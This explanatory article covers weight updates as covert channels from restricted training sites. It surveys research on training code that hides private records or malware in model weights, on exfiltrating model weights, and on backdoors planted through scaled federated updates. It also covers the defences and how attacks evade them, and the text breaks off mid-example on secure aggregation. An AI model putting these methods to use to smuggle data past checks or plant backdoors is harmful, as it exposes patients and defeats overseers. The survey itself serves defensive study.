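# Weight Updates as a Covert Channel out of Restricted Training Sites

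## What leaves a training site, and what a covert channel is

Many organisations hold data that they would like an AI model to learn from but are not allowed to share, such as hospital records, classified reports or the messages people type on their phones. A common solution is to train the model where the data are and let only the results of training out. A restricted site is a training site of this kind, where only specified data may leave, and only in limited amounts. The results of training are long lists of numbers, which can hold information their recipients don't expect. A dishonest insider, or whoever wrote the site's software, might use these numbers to smuggle out patient records, a message or a stolen model. The numbers would then be a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

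The Cancer AI Alliance runs restricted training sites at its four member cancer centres in the United States: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. The sites protect patients' clinical data, which cover more than 1 million people according to The ASCO Post's *AI as collaborator in cancer research and in clinical care*. Each centre trains a shared model behind its own firewall on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and keeps the other 30% for testing (Fred Hutch, 2026). It then sends the model's weights, along with some measures of how well the model performed, to what Dana-Farber calls a "centralized orchestration component", which merges the four sets of weights and sends the result back for another round. Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) puts the number of adjusted settings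 in the millions. Both Fred Hutch articles describe the firewalls and the merging, but neither mentions anyone inspecting the weights before they leave.

Other sites hold other kinds of secrets. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the US Department of War planned to let AI companies train models on classified data inside accredited data centres. Those models would contain information learned from surveillance reports, so any copy of them would be sensitive too. At a company that builds frontier models, the weights themselves may be what needs protecting. Thiergart's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) addresses this case.

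### Weights, gradients and updates

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up a trained model. Suppose a model has three weights: 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10. It multiplies each of three facts about a patient by its weight and adds the results to get a risk score. For a patient whose facts are 1, 2 and 0, the score is 0.50 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.10. If the right answer was 0.60, the score is 0.50 too low.

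To improve the model, the training program calculates how the error would change if each weight alone rose slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. If the program measures error as half the squared difference, each entry is the difference (−0.50) times the matching fact, which gives −0.50, −1.00 and 0. A negative entry means that raising the weight would reduce the error, so the program moves the weights in the opposite direction from the gradient. Moving them by one tenth of the gradient changes the weights to 0.55, −0.10 and 0.10. The score becomes 0.35, which halves the difference.

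After several hundred steps on many patients, the weights might be 0.62, −0.05 and 0.08. A checkpoint is that complete list saved to disk. The difference from the starting weights (+0.12, +0.15, −0.02) is a weight update, or weight delta. Anyone who has the old checkpoint and the update can add them to get the new checkpoint, so for most purposes it does not matter whether a site sends the update or the new checkpoint.

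In training across distant data centres, the weight update is also called a "pseudo-gradient". In the method of *DiLoCo* (2023), each group of machines trains its own copy of a language model for several hundred steps before the groups exchange and average their weight changes. The shared model's next step uses this average in place of a gradient, hence the name. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, described below, and says it reduces communication by a factor of roughly the number of local steps, so with 500 steps between exchanges, the groups communicate about one five-hundredth as often. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges and average less well. A guard at the exit therefore has fewer messages to check, but each one combines hundreds of steps that nobody outside has watched.

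### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only weight updates for someone else to combine. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. A central server sends the current weights to a random selection of participants. Each one trains on its own data and returns the result. The server then takes an average in which each participant counts in proportion to its data:

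new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the list of weights from participant k, nₖ is the number of examples that participant holds, and n is the total number of examples. All participants have to start from the same weights for the averaging to work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-reading models that had started from different random weights, the resulting model performed badly. When they averaged two models that had started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of 600 examples, the resulting model performed better than either one.

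Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data. For the first weight, nine of them send an update of +0.10, and the tenth sends +0.60, using the extra 0.50 to encode a message. The server averages the ten updates, so the shared weight rises by 0.15. It would have risen by 0.10 if the tenth participant had also sent +0.10. Averaging has therefore reduced the extra 0.50 to 0.05, a tenth of its size, and a reader of the merged model must distinguish it from the variation in the other nine updates. Among four cancer centres with equal amounts of data, a quarter of the signal would remain, and a participant with half of all the data would keep half its signal.

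This protection does not apply at the server, which receives every update at full strength before averaging shrinks it. McMahan and colleagues conceded that participants must still place some trust in the server.

They also argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw training data, since it is computed from them, and will usually contain much less. That limit gives little reassurance when the raw data are the secret. In the three-weight example, the third entry of the gradient was exactly zero because the patient's third fact was zero, and a reader of the gradient could work that out. McMahan and colleagues gave the same warning about a simple text model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. They judged individual records harder to recover in large networks with many examples summed together, though still open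 to attack. The limit also holds only if the program computes its update from the training data and nothing else, and a dishonest program could draw on any other file it can read.

### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

Lampson (1973) described an early version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the program can access only what the customer gives it, it can do harm in two ways. It can fail to do its job, which the customer can discover from the wrong answers, or it can leak the data to the program's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson used the term "confinement" for preventing such leaks.

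Forbidding the program all contact with other programs would stop it from leaking data, but Lampson thought the rule quite impractical. One of the leaks on his list is the bill. The program's owner has to receive it, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To remove the leak altogether, he proposed "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into the bill, for example by computing it from published prices, and the program cannot charge anything else. If masking takes too many resources, the fallback is to limit how much data the channel can carry.

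A weight update contains millions of values. It has to leave the site, and its recipient has a right to it, but the site's owner has no reference for what the values should be and so can't check them against one.

Lampson would have classed the update among the "legitimate channels", along with the bill. He reserved "covert" for effects not intended to carry information at all, such as how heavily a program loads the machine. Later usage is broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a covert channel as any "unintended or unauthorized" channel that lets "two cooperating entities" pass information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Under this definition, a permitted update with a message hidden inside it is a covert channel.

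In the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984, two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their letters only if he can read every word, so they need a letter that passes his inspection and still contains the plan. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the idea to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a host country wants to be sure that a monitoring station's coded reports contain only what both sides agreed. In Simmons's simplest example, each report has two coded versions. The host can decode either one and finds exactly the report it expects, while the receiver learns one extra bit from which version arrived.

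The host can read everything and still miss the message, because the message lies in which of many equally acceptable versions the sender chose. A choice among 1,024 such versions could carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Training also allows very many slightly different sets of weights that work about equally well.

Steganography is the general name for hiding a message inside data that look ordinary. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned "look ordinary" into mathematics by treating the warden's task as a statistical test. If P is the probability distribution of innocent messages and Q that of messages with something hidden inside, the quantity that matters is the relative entropy

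D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. At zero the hiding is perfect, and the warden can do no better than guess. If D is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which for ε = 0.1 is about 93%. Cachin was careful about what this proves. A string of random bits hides a message perfectly among other random strings, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. Everything depends on how well the warden knows what innocent messages look like, and for weight updates that is a hard thing to know.

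### Entropy as a ceiling

In information theory, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, in bits per message or per second. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Entropy is the average surprise, H = −Σ p log₂ p. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives capacity as the maximum of H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver gets out, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Noise raises H(X|Y). When someone tries to read one participant's signal in a merged model, the other participants' updates act as noise.

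Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be very misleading for short messages. In an example from Moskowitz and Kang, the first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. This channel has zero capacity, but it still delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units. A low capacity therefore protects something very large, such as a model, much better than it protects a password.

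There is also an upper limit on how much information an output can carry. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove that nobody can recover a message without error if its entropy exceeds the entropy of the output that carries it, rounded up to a whole bit. If recovery were possible, the output would encode the message in fewer bits than Claude Shannon's source coding theorem allows.

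If the site may release only the result of one training step on the three weights from the earlier example, and the starting weights, the patient and the step size are all known, the result must be 0.55, −0.10, 0.10. It has probability 1 and entropy 0, so it cannot carry a message. If the program can instead choose which of four patients to use, and each gives a different result, the choice can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

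"Known" here means known to whoever does the checking. The outside recipient has not seen the patient's record and may well learn something about it from the honest result. A checker inside the site has the record, so it can repeat the sum and block any other answer. This is Lampson's masking applied to training, and it is the idea behind recomputation as a defence. Without such a checker, a dishonest program can write any numbers, so three weights stored at 16 bits each can carry up to 48 bits, and ten million can carry up to 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes. Even with a checker, some variation remains, because computers round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. Rinberg and colleagues found that in chatbot replies, once the model, prompt and random seed are fixed, this small variation is nearly all the freedom an attacker has left.

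### Four kinds of cargo

An update might carry private training data, a message, a backdoor or a copy of a model. These differ in size and in what they require of the recipient.

As the word-counting example showed, a curious recipient can learn private data from an ordinary update, with no help from inside the site. If the training code deliberately hides records in the weights, the recipient has to know how to extract them, so the likely recipient is the code's author or a partner.

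The sender and receiver of a covert message must always agree beforehand on what the pattern means, as the prisoners must. In federated learning, they could be two participants, with the server in the warden's role, relaying the message without detecting it. The receiver then sees only the merged weights, so with ten participants the signal is cut to a tenth of its strength.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Nobody has to decode it, and the recipient, who is the victim, only has to merge the update and use the model. The attacker later needs some way to present the trigger to the model.

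Smuggling out a copy of a model requires an outside accomplice and the transfer of a lot of data. Rinberg and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a server and coordinates with an outside party, and they use a 1-terabyte model as an example. Sending that model out in 20-megabyte updates would take 50,000 updates, even if they contained nothing else. Model size is one of the defender's main advantages and the reason for egress caps, which limit how much data may leave in a given time. But a site that is training a terabyte model may need to send out updates of about a terabyte. And if the secret is the model being trained, a thief who has the starting checkpoint can get the trained model by adding the honest update to it, without hiding any data in the update.

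Stolen records, messages and model copies hidden in weight updates are useless until somebody extracts them. If the only recipient is trustworthy and its computers are uncompromised, nobody does. The recipient averages each update with the others and, if its operators follow the advice of McMahan and colleagues, discards the individual updates. A backdoor still works under those conditions, because it does its damage when an honest recipient uses the model. Where the weights go next also matters. The cancer alliance returns its merged model to all four centres, and a developer that publishes its weights makes them available to anyone.

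## Training code that hides private data in the model

Organisations that train models on private records rarely write the whole training program themselves. They download it, buy it or get it from a partner, then run it with full access to the records. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) asked how much a dishonest supplier of such a program could learn about the records if only the finished model left the site.

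In their scenario, the supplier writes the training code but sees neither the data nor the training. The code runs in isolation and cannot send anything out, and the data holder erases everything except the model when training ends. Before releasing the model, the data holder tests it on records held back from training and checks that it does not do much better on the training records. A model with data hidden inside it therefore has to pass these tests as a good ordinary model would. Such arrangements already existed in 2017. Algorithmia, an online marketplace for algorithms, could run a developer's program on a customer's data without internet access, and it advised customers who worried about leaks to use only programs restricted in this way.

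How much the supplier gets depends on what the data holder releases. If the data holder releases the weights ("white-box" access), the supplier can read every number in the model. If it only lets people use the model through an app or a website ("black-box" access), the supplier can submit inputs and see the answers. Song and colleagues studied the most restrictive form of black-box access, in which each answer is only a label, such as "male" or "female", with no measure of confidence. A restricted site that sends out weight updates gives the recipient white-box access.

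### Why weights have room to spare

A computer that stores a weight in 32 bits normally uses 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its rough size and 23 for its exact digits. Most of those 23 bits barely affect a model's accuracy. When Song and colleagues overwrote the 18 lowest bits of every weight in a model that recognises objects in photographs, its accuracy fell from 92.89% to 92.75%. Overwriting those bits changes a weight of 0.55 by less than 0.016. In two models that sort newsgroup posts by topic, they overwrote 22 bits, which could move a weight of 0.55 anywhere between 0.50 and 0.75. Accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points in one model and fell by 0.11 in the other. These models add up many weighted inputs to score each possible answer, so errors in different weights partly cancel out. The remaining error changes the model's answer only if it changes which score is highest.

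Large models also have more weights than their task needs. Engineers often "prune" a trained model by setting its least important weights to zero, and they can remove a large share of the weights before accuracy suffers. During training, this surplus lets a model memorise data unrelated to its task. Song and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to tell men's faces from women's, and gave each the same amount of hidden data to memorise. The networks were about equally good at the task, but the smaller ones reproduced the hidden data much less accurately.

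Many current models store each weight in 16 bits or fewer, which leaves fewer unused bits per weight. But large language models have billions of weights, while the models in the 2017 experiments had between 300,000 and 2.6 million.

### What the supplier could recover

Song and colleagues tested four ways to hide data. The simplest overwrites the low-order digits of the weights with the data after training. Two others adjust the weights during training so that either their values or their signs encode the data. In the training code, both look much like regularisation, a routine technique that keeps weights from growing too large.

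The remaining method works even when the supplier sees only the model's answers. The training code adds made-up examples to the training set, with labels that encode the private data, and the model memorises them while learning its real task. The supplier later submits the same examples and reads the data from the answers. Adding artificial examples is also a common and legitimate way to improve a model.

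The table gives results for a model that classifies faces as male or female. With no data hidden in it, the model was right 97.44% of the time. Pixel errors are on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Where the data are | Access needed | Amount recovered | Average pixel error | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order digits | Weights | 9.2 million bits, enough for about 460 uncompressed images | 0 | −0.11 points |
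| Values of the weights | Weights | 200 images | 15.0 | −0.16 points |
| Signs of the weights | Weights | 25 images | 0.15 | +0.01 points |
| Memorised examples | Answers only | 17 images | 11.4 | −0.50 points |

A data holder would have no reason to reject any of these models. Hiding data reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. In a model that had to recognise 530 different people, memorised examples reduced accuracy by up to 3.72 points, hiding data in the signs by up to 2.63, and using the low-order digits by only 0.13. The newsgroup models leaked the most. Their low-order digits held 57 million bits, enough for 70% of the training posts in compressed form.

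Recovering the 17 faces from answers alone took 170,000 queries, because each answer revealed only one bit. Limiting queries would make this much slower. But Song and colleagues pointed out that recovering even one medical image would be a serious breach of privacy.

### A model as a storage channel

*DeepMem* (Al Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a storage channel that the training program writes to and someone outside reads from. The paper estimates the channel's capacity by counting the weights that pruning can remove with little loss of accuracy and multiplying by the number of bits in each. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million weights, pruning could remove up to 95%. This gives about 22.3 million spare weights, or 714 million bits (89 megabytes).

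Al Mamun and colleagues called this an upper bound, but the model could hold more because the weights left after pruning also have spare digits. The strict limit is the size of the whole file, 752 million bits in this case. Their figures for LeNet-5, a much smaller model, conflict with each other. They reported pruning more than half of its 61,000 weights, which would free at least 976,000 bits, but they listed only 1,729 available weights and a capacity of about 55,000 bits.

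Someone who can only query the model can recover a small fraction of this. Al Mamun and colleagues trained ResNet50 to memorise 900,000 random decimal digits, or about 3 million bits, which is less than half a percent of their estimate. The model still classified 88% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 95% for a clean model. In a smaller test, they hid nine photographs of celebrities and recovered 99.9% of the data correctly, and the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

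Avoiding detection reduced the capacity further. The made-up examples looked nothing like real training images, and simple statistical tests on the training set detected them. Al Mamun and colleagues then tried a disguised version that adds small marks to ordinary images. LeNet-5 could store about 2,900 digits this way with a 2-point loss in accuracy, compared with 20,000 digits in the undisguised version.

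Other researchers have hidden whole files, usually malware, in a model's weights. In 2021 Zhi Wang, Chaoge Liu and Xiang Cui published EvilModel, which put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image classifier while reducing its accuracy by less than 1%. None of the antivirus programs on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged it. MaleficNet 2.0, which Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues described in 2024, spreads the file across many weights and adds error correction, so the file can survive changes that would erase the weights' low-order digits.

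Malware hidden this way is harmless until another program extracts and runs it, so defenders can watch for those steps. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that detects malicious models by their behaviour when they run, and reports four real-world malware samples. This monitoring protects the computer that loads the model, but it can't stop an accomplice from reading stolen records out of the weights on their own computer.

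### Newer attacks, and the federated version

Rounding a model's weights erases data hidden in their low-order digits. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, designed an attack called GradLock to avoid this. Their code stores training images in whole weights and prevents training from changing those weights, while the rest of the model adapts around them. They hid 100 images in each of several image classifiers and recovered them with a structural similarity of 1.000, on a scale where 1 means identical. At the setting they chose, the model had room for about 146 small images, with negligible loss of accuracy. Models with a narrow final section had less spare capacity, and some lost more than 7% of their accuracy.

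Kim and colleagues specifically consider restricted sites, naming trusted research environments and data clean rooms, where auditors typically check for stolen files but don't examine what the weights contain. They also describe a federated version of the attack, in which a dishonest server sends participants its training code and then reads their private data from the updates they return. The server does this before averaging the updates, so averaging doesn't protect the participants.

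*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) lists training code supplied in federated learning as one route for a similar attack, though the paper's experiments involved tampering with the training of single models. A memory backdoor makes a model output a stored training record when it receives a particular trigger. The triggers are indexed, so the attacker can retrieve the stolen records in order. Triggers outside the index produce only noise, which helps the attacker distinguish real records from invented ones.

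The damage to the models' normal performance varied widely. An image classifier that stored 5,000 of the 50,000 images in its dataset reproduced them with a similarity of 0.915, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. A data holder who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would notice the drop. A model that outlines regions in brain scans memorised its entire dataset of about 3,000 images, and its performance fell by only 4.2%. Luzon and colleagues think such models are especially vulnerable because their normal output is already an image.

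They also tested a language model with 783 million weights. It stored 10,000 programming exercises and returned a working equivalent of the original program for 96% of them, as judged by another AI model. Retrieving each exercise took one query. Ordinary written instructions were harder to recover. When the model stored 5,000 of them, only 27% came back nearly perfect.

These attacks need far fewer queries than the one by Song and colleagues. An image took 27 queries, compared with 10,000 for each face in the 2017 experiment. Much of the difference arises because Luzon and colleagues assumed that the service shows the attacker a numerical score for every possible answer. A service that returned only the top answer would therefore remove most of the advantage.

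A supplier may also want only to learn whose records the data holder used in training, rather than to recover a whole record. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) found that malicious code can reliably reveal this to a supplier with black-box access. If the model was trained on cancer patients, a person's presence in the data reveals that they have had cancer. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) examines the threat to organisations that adapt a language model on their own computers, where the malicious code is part of the model they download.

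### What honest updates reveal

Training code can leak records even when it isn't designed to. Song and colleagues compared deliberate leaks to a covert channel and unintended ones to a side channel, where information escapes without a sender.

In the three-weight model from the previous section, the gradient (−0.50, −1.00 and 0) was the patient's facts (1, 2 and 0) multiplied by −0.50, so anyone who sees the gradient learns the facts up to a common factor. Most models also add one weight to the score regardless of the input. Its entry in the gradient would be −0.50, and dividing the other entries by it gives back 1, 2 and 0.

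Division alone is not enough to recover a record when the network is deep or the program sums the gradients of many patients. Attackers instead use gradient inversion. They guess the record, calculate the gradient that guess would produce, and adjust the guess until its gradient matches the real one. Kim and colleagues say two such methods, DLG and iDLG, have reconstructed images down to the pixel from updates in federated learning. These methods need the gradients that participants share during training, so they don't work on a finished model.

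Finished models trained without such code leak much less training data. Kim and colleagues tried three methods of reconstructing handwritten digits from these models, and the average similarity was about 0.55. The methods tended to produce a typical digit rather than a particular one from the training set. For images that GradLock had hidden in the model, the similarity was 1.000 and extraction took less than a second.

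Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server see the sum of all the updates but not individual updates. It does not stop every attack. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists one attack that works out private properties of the participants from the merged model despite secure aggregation, and another that bypasses secure aggregation to recover private labels.

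### Checking the code

The most direct defence against malicious training code is to read it before running it. Song and colleagues advised data holders to insist on seeing and understanding the code, but doubted that inspection would always work, because most of their techniques for hiding data look like standard practice.

Kim and colleagues tested whether 30 final-year software students would notice GradLock hidden in the code for a face-recognition task. The students had general programming experience but knew little about deep learning. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with the help of an AI code reviewer. (The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 93.3%, but one success in 30 is a failure rate of 96.7%.) Because the students lacked specialist knowledge, the study is a weak test of what a professional security review could find. It is better evidence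 of how many people inspect the code at all.

A digital signature lets a site confirm who issued a program and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an outsider from slipping malicious code into a trusted library. It doesn't help if the supplier is the attacker, as in Song and colleagues' scenario, because the supplier will sign the malicious version. A signature is useful against such a supplier when it comes from someone who has reviewed the code and has nothing to gain from the data.

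The data holder can also inspect the training set after the program has added its own examples. Al Mamun and colleagues could easily see the undisguised examples there, but the disguised ones blended in with the real images.

### Looking for hidden data in the weights

Even if nobody catches the malicious code, its effects may show up in the weights. Song and colleagues plotted the weights of one layer in a model with no hidden data and got a bell curve centred on zero. Hiding images in the values of the weights gave the curve a clearly different shape. Hiding data in the signs pulled the weights closer to zero, much as ordinary regularisation does. Hiding data in memorised examples made no visible difference, because the training itself was normal.

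The data holder can use such a test only if they know what normal weights look like for that particular model. Kim and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten GradLock models on each of three image collections and measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their weights. On this measure, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely separate ones, the gaps were 0.043, 0.035 and 0.158. They concluded that the attack stays within the normal variation between training runs.

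Their data suggest that defenders have a slightly better chance of detection than that. In the collection with the largest gap, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.106 in the GradLock models and 0.214 in the clean ones. A defender with ten clean models for comparison might well notice the difference. However, a hospital training its first model on its own records has no clean models to compare it with. It would have to train some using code it already trusts, and if it had such code, it would have little need for the supplier's.

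Luzon and colleagues detected memory backdoors with nearly perfect accuracy by measuring the entropy of queries and answers instead of examining the weights. The entropy was abnormal in either the trigger or the model's response. For language models, they suggested removing random-looking strings from users' prompts, but they did not measure how well this works. These filters protect a service that receives queries from outside. They do not stop a dishonest server in federated learning, which has the weights and can run its queries privately.

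### Rounding, noise, pruning and retraining

A site can also alter every model before release to try to destroy any hidden data. This works very well against data hidden in low-order digits, which Song and colleagues proposed replacing with random noise. They didn't test this defense separately, but it should reduce accuracy about as much as their attack did, because the attack filled the same digits with encrypted data, and well-encrypted data look random. In the object-recognition model, the attack reduced accuracy by 0.14 points.

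Kim and colleagues confirmed that data in low-order digits do not survive rounding, pruning or retraining. They described the loss as catastrophic and left the method out of their further tests. GradLock held up better:

- Erasing the low-order digits made no visible difference to the hidden images.
- After rounding to 8 bits per weight, the objects in them were still identifiable.
- Pruning 30% of the weights removed some of the colour but left outlines and facial features.
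- Twenty further rounds of training on the pruned model added visible noise, though the faces remained recognisable.

These findings rest on example pictures, without similarity scores, so it is hard to tell how close each treatment came to succeeding.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested whether pruning and retraining could remove memorised examples from LeNet-5. Pruning quickly made the hidden data less accurate, but some of the signal remained even with more than half of the weights gone. The undisguised version was easier to clean because its hidden data deteriorated before the model's normal performance did. In the disguised version both deteriorated together, so the defender had to sacrifice the model's accuracy. Retraining on clean data damaged the undisguised data faster than the disguised data. It did not harm the model's normal performance, and sometimes improved it slightly.

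Kim and colleagues also suggested shuffling the weights, but did not test it. Reordering a network's internal units does not change its outputs, as long as their connections move with them, but an attacker who expects the data in particular positions would struggle to find it. Shuffling suits a finished model better than federated learning, where participants who shuffled differently would ruin the average.

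These treatments work better when the attacker has not planned for them. An attacker who expects rounding can store the data in more significant digits, and one who expects noise can use error correction to compensate for some of it. Both methods reduce how much hidden data an update can carry, so a treatment is still useful even if it doesn't destroy all of the data.

### Differential privacy and its limits

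Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training program that uses some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, for example, adding or removing one patient can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. No analysis of the released model can therefore reveal much about whether that patient was in the data. The usual training method limits the size of each record's gradient and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. It satisfies a slightly weaker version of the definition, which allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

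Adding noise during training is a strong defence against gradient inversion and other attacks on honest training. It is much weaker against the supplier imagined by Song and colleagues, because the guarantee holds only if the program adds the noise. A dishonest supplier can leave the noise out, or use "random" numbers that it can reproduce and subtract later, so the noise has to come from code that the data holder controls.

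The guarantee also weakens for groups. If two datasets differ in k records, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 100 records, it is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. Differential privacy therefore offers little protection for facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a certain disease. *QuanText* (2026) treats such proportions as secrets separate from the attributes of individual records, and *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) warns that differential privacy may fail to protect them. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can make them easier to infer. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference From Poisoning*, guessed such facts with more than 90% accuracy when they controlled 9–10% of the data.

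The definition does not protect secrets that are outside the training data. Suppose the computer also stores a password, and a malicious program ignores the patients and writes the password into the weights. Adding or removing a patient doesn't change the result, so the two probabilities are equal and ε is 0. This is perfect privacy under the definition, even though the program has leaked the entire password. The same would be true if the program wrote a message from an insider or a stolen copy of another model into the weights.

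Noise can still limit such leaks if the site adds it to the whole update at the exit. Suppose that the site's own trusted code scales down any update longer than 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It then adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. For an update with d entries, maximum length C and noise σ, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits the capacity to

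(d / 2) × log₂(1 + C² / (dσ²)) bits.

With 10 million entries, the limit is about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, compared with 20 megabytes without the noise. It applies to every kind of secret.

The noise also obscures the legitimate update. Across 10 million entries, the noise has a total length of about 32, while the update has a length of at most 1. Averaging over four cancer centres would only halve the noise, and it would take about 1,000 participants to bring its length down to 1.

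## Backdoors planted through model updates

The attacks in the previous section move secrets out of a site. A backdoor instead changes how the model behaves for anyone who accepts the update, and no secret has to leave. Suppose several banks train a shared fraud detector, and someone at one of them crafts an update that makes the model approve any payment with a certain reference number. The other banks merge the update, test the new model on ordinary payments, find nothing wrong and start using it. An egress cap does not help, because the update contains no more numbers than a normal one.

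### One participant in one round

Poisoning is tampering with a model's training to corrupt the model. Early attacks altered only the training data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) showed that a participant in federated learning can do much more, because it also controls the weights it submits. The attacker in the paper controls one or a few participants, but not the server or anyone else's training. The attacker wants the merged model to perform its normal task as well as before so that nobody investigates.

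An attacker who only trains on altered examples has little lasting effect, because averaging dilutes the update and later updates from honest participants overwrite what remains. In the attack described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker scales up the update so that the backdoor survives the averaging.

They tested this on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained a model to recognise objects in photographs, and the server picked ten at random in each round. The backdoor made the model label cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 participants, each with the posts of one Reddit user, trained a model to predict the next word, as a phone keyboard does. The backdoor made it complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a word the attacker chose. Ordinary users can trigger either backdoor by photographing a striped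 car or typing the phrase, so the attacker does not need to be present.

When the server picked one malicious participant in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time at first, then gradually faded. Accuracy on the normal task was unaffected. Altering only the training data failed completely under the same conditions. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once, each at least 90% reliable, and normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

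An attacker who controls several participants is picked for more training rounds and can renew the backdoor. When the attacker controlled 8 of roughly 80,000 participants, the word-prediction backdoor worked 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds. That is a high rate for a model that predicts at most about 20% of ordinary words correctly. Attackers who only altered training data needed far more participants. The paper's introduction gives 400, but its results give 2.5%, or about 2,000.

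Early in training, honest updates are large and soon overwrite a backdoor. Near the end they mostly cancel out, so a backdoor planted then can last for a long time. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls this kind of attack highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, because it assumes a stronger attacker. It adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish over later rounds.

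### Limiting, filtering and testing updates

A server that can see each update can limit its size before averaging by shrinking any update whose length exceeds a maximum. An update of (3, 4) has length 5, so with a maximum of 1 the server divides it by 5 and uses (0.6, 0.8). This takes little compute and counters an attacker who relies on enlarging an update, but it doesn't change a malicious update that is already within the maximum.

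The server can also discount outliers. Suppose five participants send 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.90 for one weight. The last value pulls the average up to 0.262, but the median is 0.11. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three is also 0.11. Another method, Krum, compares whole updates instead of single weights. It keeps the update closest to its neighbours and discards the others.

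But honest participants can also be outliers. A hospital that treats an unusual disease will send an unusual update, and the shared model needs to learn from it. With no attacker present, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor was 16.2% accurate when trained with medians, compared with 19.3% with averaging. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on an image task with 1,000 participants. Plain averaging, size limits and trimmed means all reached 86.6% accuracy, while medians reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

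Krum also made the backdoor attack easier. Honest updates were widely scattered, so a malicious update that stayed close to the current model had a good chance of being selected. Krum then applied that update without diluting it by averaging.

Adding random noise to the average can hide any trace of a single participant that remains after the size limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this combination with 1,000 participants per round. The attack still worked for some phrases if the attacker controlled at least 50 participants. In one test, five of the ten phrases needed a larger update than the limit allowed. Stricter limits and more noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced the model's normal accuracy.

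Finally, the server can test the model on held-out data, which nobody used in training. This catches participants who damage the model's general performance, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives the same reason why typical evaluations of language models can miss backdoors.

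### Secure aggregation

Most of these defences require the server to examine individual updates, which can reveal the participants' private records. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In the usual design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three participants want to send 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60. The first and second share the number 5, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 7:

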